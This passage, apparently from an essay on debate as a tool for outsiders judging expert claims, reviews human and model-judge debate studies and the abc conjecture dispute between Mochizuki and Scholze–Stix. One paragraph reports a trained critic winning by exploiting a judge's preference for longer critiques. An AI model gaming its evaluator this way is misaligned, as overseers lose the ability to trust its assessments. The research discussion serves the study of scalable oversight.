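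Of the 92 judges who were then asked about the same pair of statements, 38 had been right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards, a rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The debates corrected 19 judges and misled four. Another 80 judges had a single adviser, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The main difference lies in who changed their minds:

| | Judges who started wrong and switched | Judges who started right and switched |
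|---|---|---|
| Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Single adviser | 41% | 44% |

A single adviser moved people toward the right answer about as often as toward the wrong one and raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. With two debaters, judges mostly changed their minds when they had been wrong.

The final accuracy of 57.6 per cent was still low. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also started lower than the others, which left more room for improvement. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked them. Discussion among outsiders after a debate did not help either. In another group that tried it, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

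### A different question about the same topic

A judge can reach a better verdict on one claim without learning anything general about the subject, perhaps by noticing that one debater dodged a question or by remembering a single statistic. To test whether judges also learn something general, Carro and colleagues had 89 other judges read a debate about one pair of statements and then answer about a different pair from the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge can work this out if he has learned that airlines carried passengers on supersonic aircraft, but not if he only knows who won the debate.

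Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4 per cent on the new question afterwards. The result was not statistically significant, and the likely range for the final figure (49 to 67 per cent) includes the rate expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues note that judges who answered about the debated statements scored almost the same, 57.6 per cent, and suggest that the benefit carried over to the new question. But the range for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is compatible with either complete transfer or none. If true accuracy on the new questions were 58.4 per cent, a study would need about 275 independent judges to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

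If something did carry over, it was probably a simple fact. On the new question, the 48 judges who had started with the false general belief went from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent, while the 41 who had started with the true one did not improve, going from 73.2 to 70.7 per cent. "Airlines flew passengers at supersonic speed" is background that is easy to write down, and the debaters had to mention it to make their case. Learning it does not make a judge better at weighing an engineer's argument about sonic booms. To find out whether debates can teach that kind of judgement, researchers would need new questions that the general fact does not answer.

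### When the judge is a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. Three of five pairings of models gained about 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, and the other two gained nothing. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was only about as good as the judge. Those judges also did much less checking after reading a critique, and reported the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. The first critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

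The conditions sound sensible for people too, since an outsider gains nothing from an opponent who knows no more than he does, or from objections he doesn't check. But the evidence consists of five pairings of models, and both conditions were missing in the two that failed, so we can't tell which one mattered. A model can also test an objection by tracing a short program step by step, while a person with a few minutes and no training may not be able to check it at all. And the judge had all the relevant information in front of it, which was not the case with the nightly report.

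Carro and colleagues also found direct evidence that the same kind of debate affects people and models differently. When they gave their debates to Claude Sonnet 4, its accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that could be chance. Of the five commercial models they tested without first giving them a false belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. These models probably already had most of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information than it gave people.

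In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker model judge. In early trials the critiques grew longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this, and training with a critic then worked better than training without one. Kenton and colleagues admit that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a point properly. If a claim needs two pages of background, a limit that stops critics from winning by length would also cut off most of what the judge needs to know.

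### A proof that came down to one step

One long dispute in mathematics has shrunk much as a debate is supposed to, and it is still not settled. It concerns the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers with no common factor such that a + b = c. Let rad(abc) be the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. For 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so rad(abc) is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture says that c rarely exceeds rad(abc) by much. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy

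c > rad(abc)^(1 + ε)

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. *Easy as ABC* (2022) recounts that workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not persuade other mathematicians. Few of them could follow the papers, and those who doubted the proof could not point to a definite error.

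In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue it. According to a magazine report reposted in Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, they objected to reasoning near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper. The corollary is an inequality that, if true, implies the abc conjecture (nLab, *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12*). So within a week, opponents had narrowed a dispute about hundreds of pages to one short step, but outsiders still couldn't judge whether that step was valid.

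### What each side says the other missed

The disputed step compares quantities that belong to several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix hold, roughly, that these copies are alike in every way that matters, so they can be treated as the same object if one keeps track of how they line up. When Scholze and Stix did this, factors of 1, 4, 9 and so on appeared between the copies and could not all be removed. Allowing for these factors makes the inequality too weak to prove anything. They think Mochizuki has failed to see that labelling the copies separately adds nothing.

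Mochizuki replies that Scholze and Stix simplified away the theory itself. He maintains that the copies must stay distinct because the argument depends on how they relate to one another. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls his critics the "redundant copies school" and devotes sections to the need for long-term interaction and to what makes someone an expert. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) lists the identification of copies among the critics' "mathematical misunderstandings". On his account, Scholze and Stix lacked background that a week of argument could not supply.

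A third mathematician thinks both sides are wrong. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Mochizuki's proof has a gap because he never properly established that there are two or more of the structures he compares. Joshi says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that several such structures cannot exist. His own work is meant to supply them. In *Report on Scholze Stix Mochizuki Controversy*, he complains that neither side has been willing to acknowledge that work publicly, and that Mochizuki has rejected it in colourful language.

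Someone could say "you would need years to see why this works" whether Mochizuki is right and his critics are missing something, or Scholze and Stix are right and no amount of study would make the step valid. A debater in an ordinary debate could say the same, truthfully or not, and the judge would have no way to check.

An outsider can still use Goldman's other sources of evidence, and most of them favour Scholze and Stix. A journal published the proof, but *Latest on abc* points out that Mochizuki is its chief editor and that two colleagues from his institute made the announcement. Scholze told *Nature* at the time that his judgement had not changed. The mathematicians who vouched for the proof were mostly close to Mochizuki. It is hard to know how much their agreement counts, because they may have acquired the understanding that he says takes years, or they may resemble the guru's followers.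 An outsider may well be reasonable to side with Scholze and Stix on these grounds, but he would be relying on evidence about the people involved without having assessed the disputed step himself.

We can learn little from the case about how often disputes end this way. It is famous because mathematicians usually agree soon after somebody points to a gap. But it shows that judges can disagree about what a claim's terms allow even when the claim is short and precisely located.

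### Checking the step by computer

Mathematicians could settle the matter in Mochizuki's favour by writing the whole proof in Lean and having the program check it. Mochizuki's preliminary progress report from April, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), includes "skeletal Lean code" for the passage that leads to Corollary 3.12. He presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification. In a separate project, LANA, the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan aims to formalise the main theorems of the field that the theory builds on, and to verify the theory itself. The centre accepts that mathematicians have not reached a consensus.

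A skeleton shows how the statements depend on one another, but it settles little until someone fills in the definitions and proofs. The two sides disagree about precisely these details, which determine whether the copies are really distinct. If the program accepted a version of the corollary, critics could still ask whether the definitions in that version match those in the papers.

A complete proof of the abc conjecture in Lean would avoid that question. The conjecture takes only a few lines to state, and any number theorist can confirm that those lines match the conjecture. If Lean accepted a proof from the ordinary axioms of mathematics, nobody would need to understand Mochizuki's theory to know that the conjecture is true. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the people writing the code had misunderstood him too.
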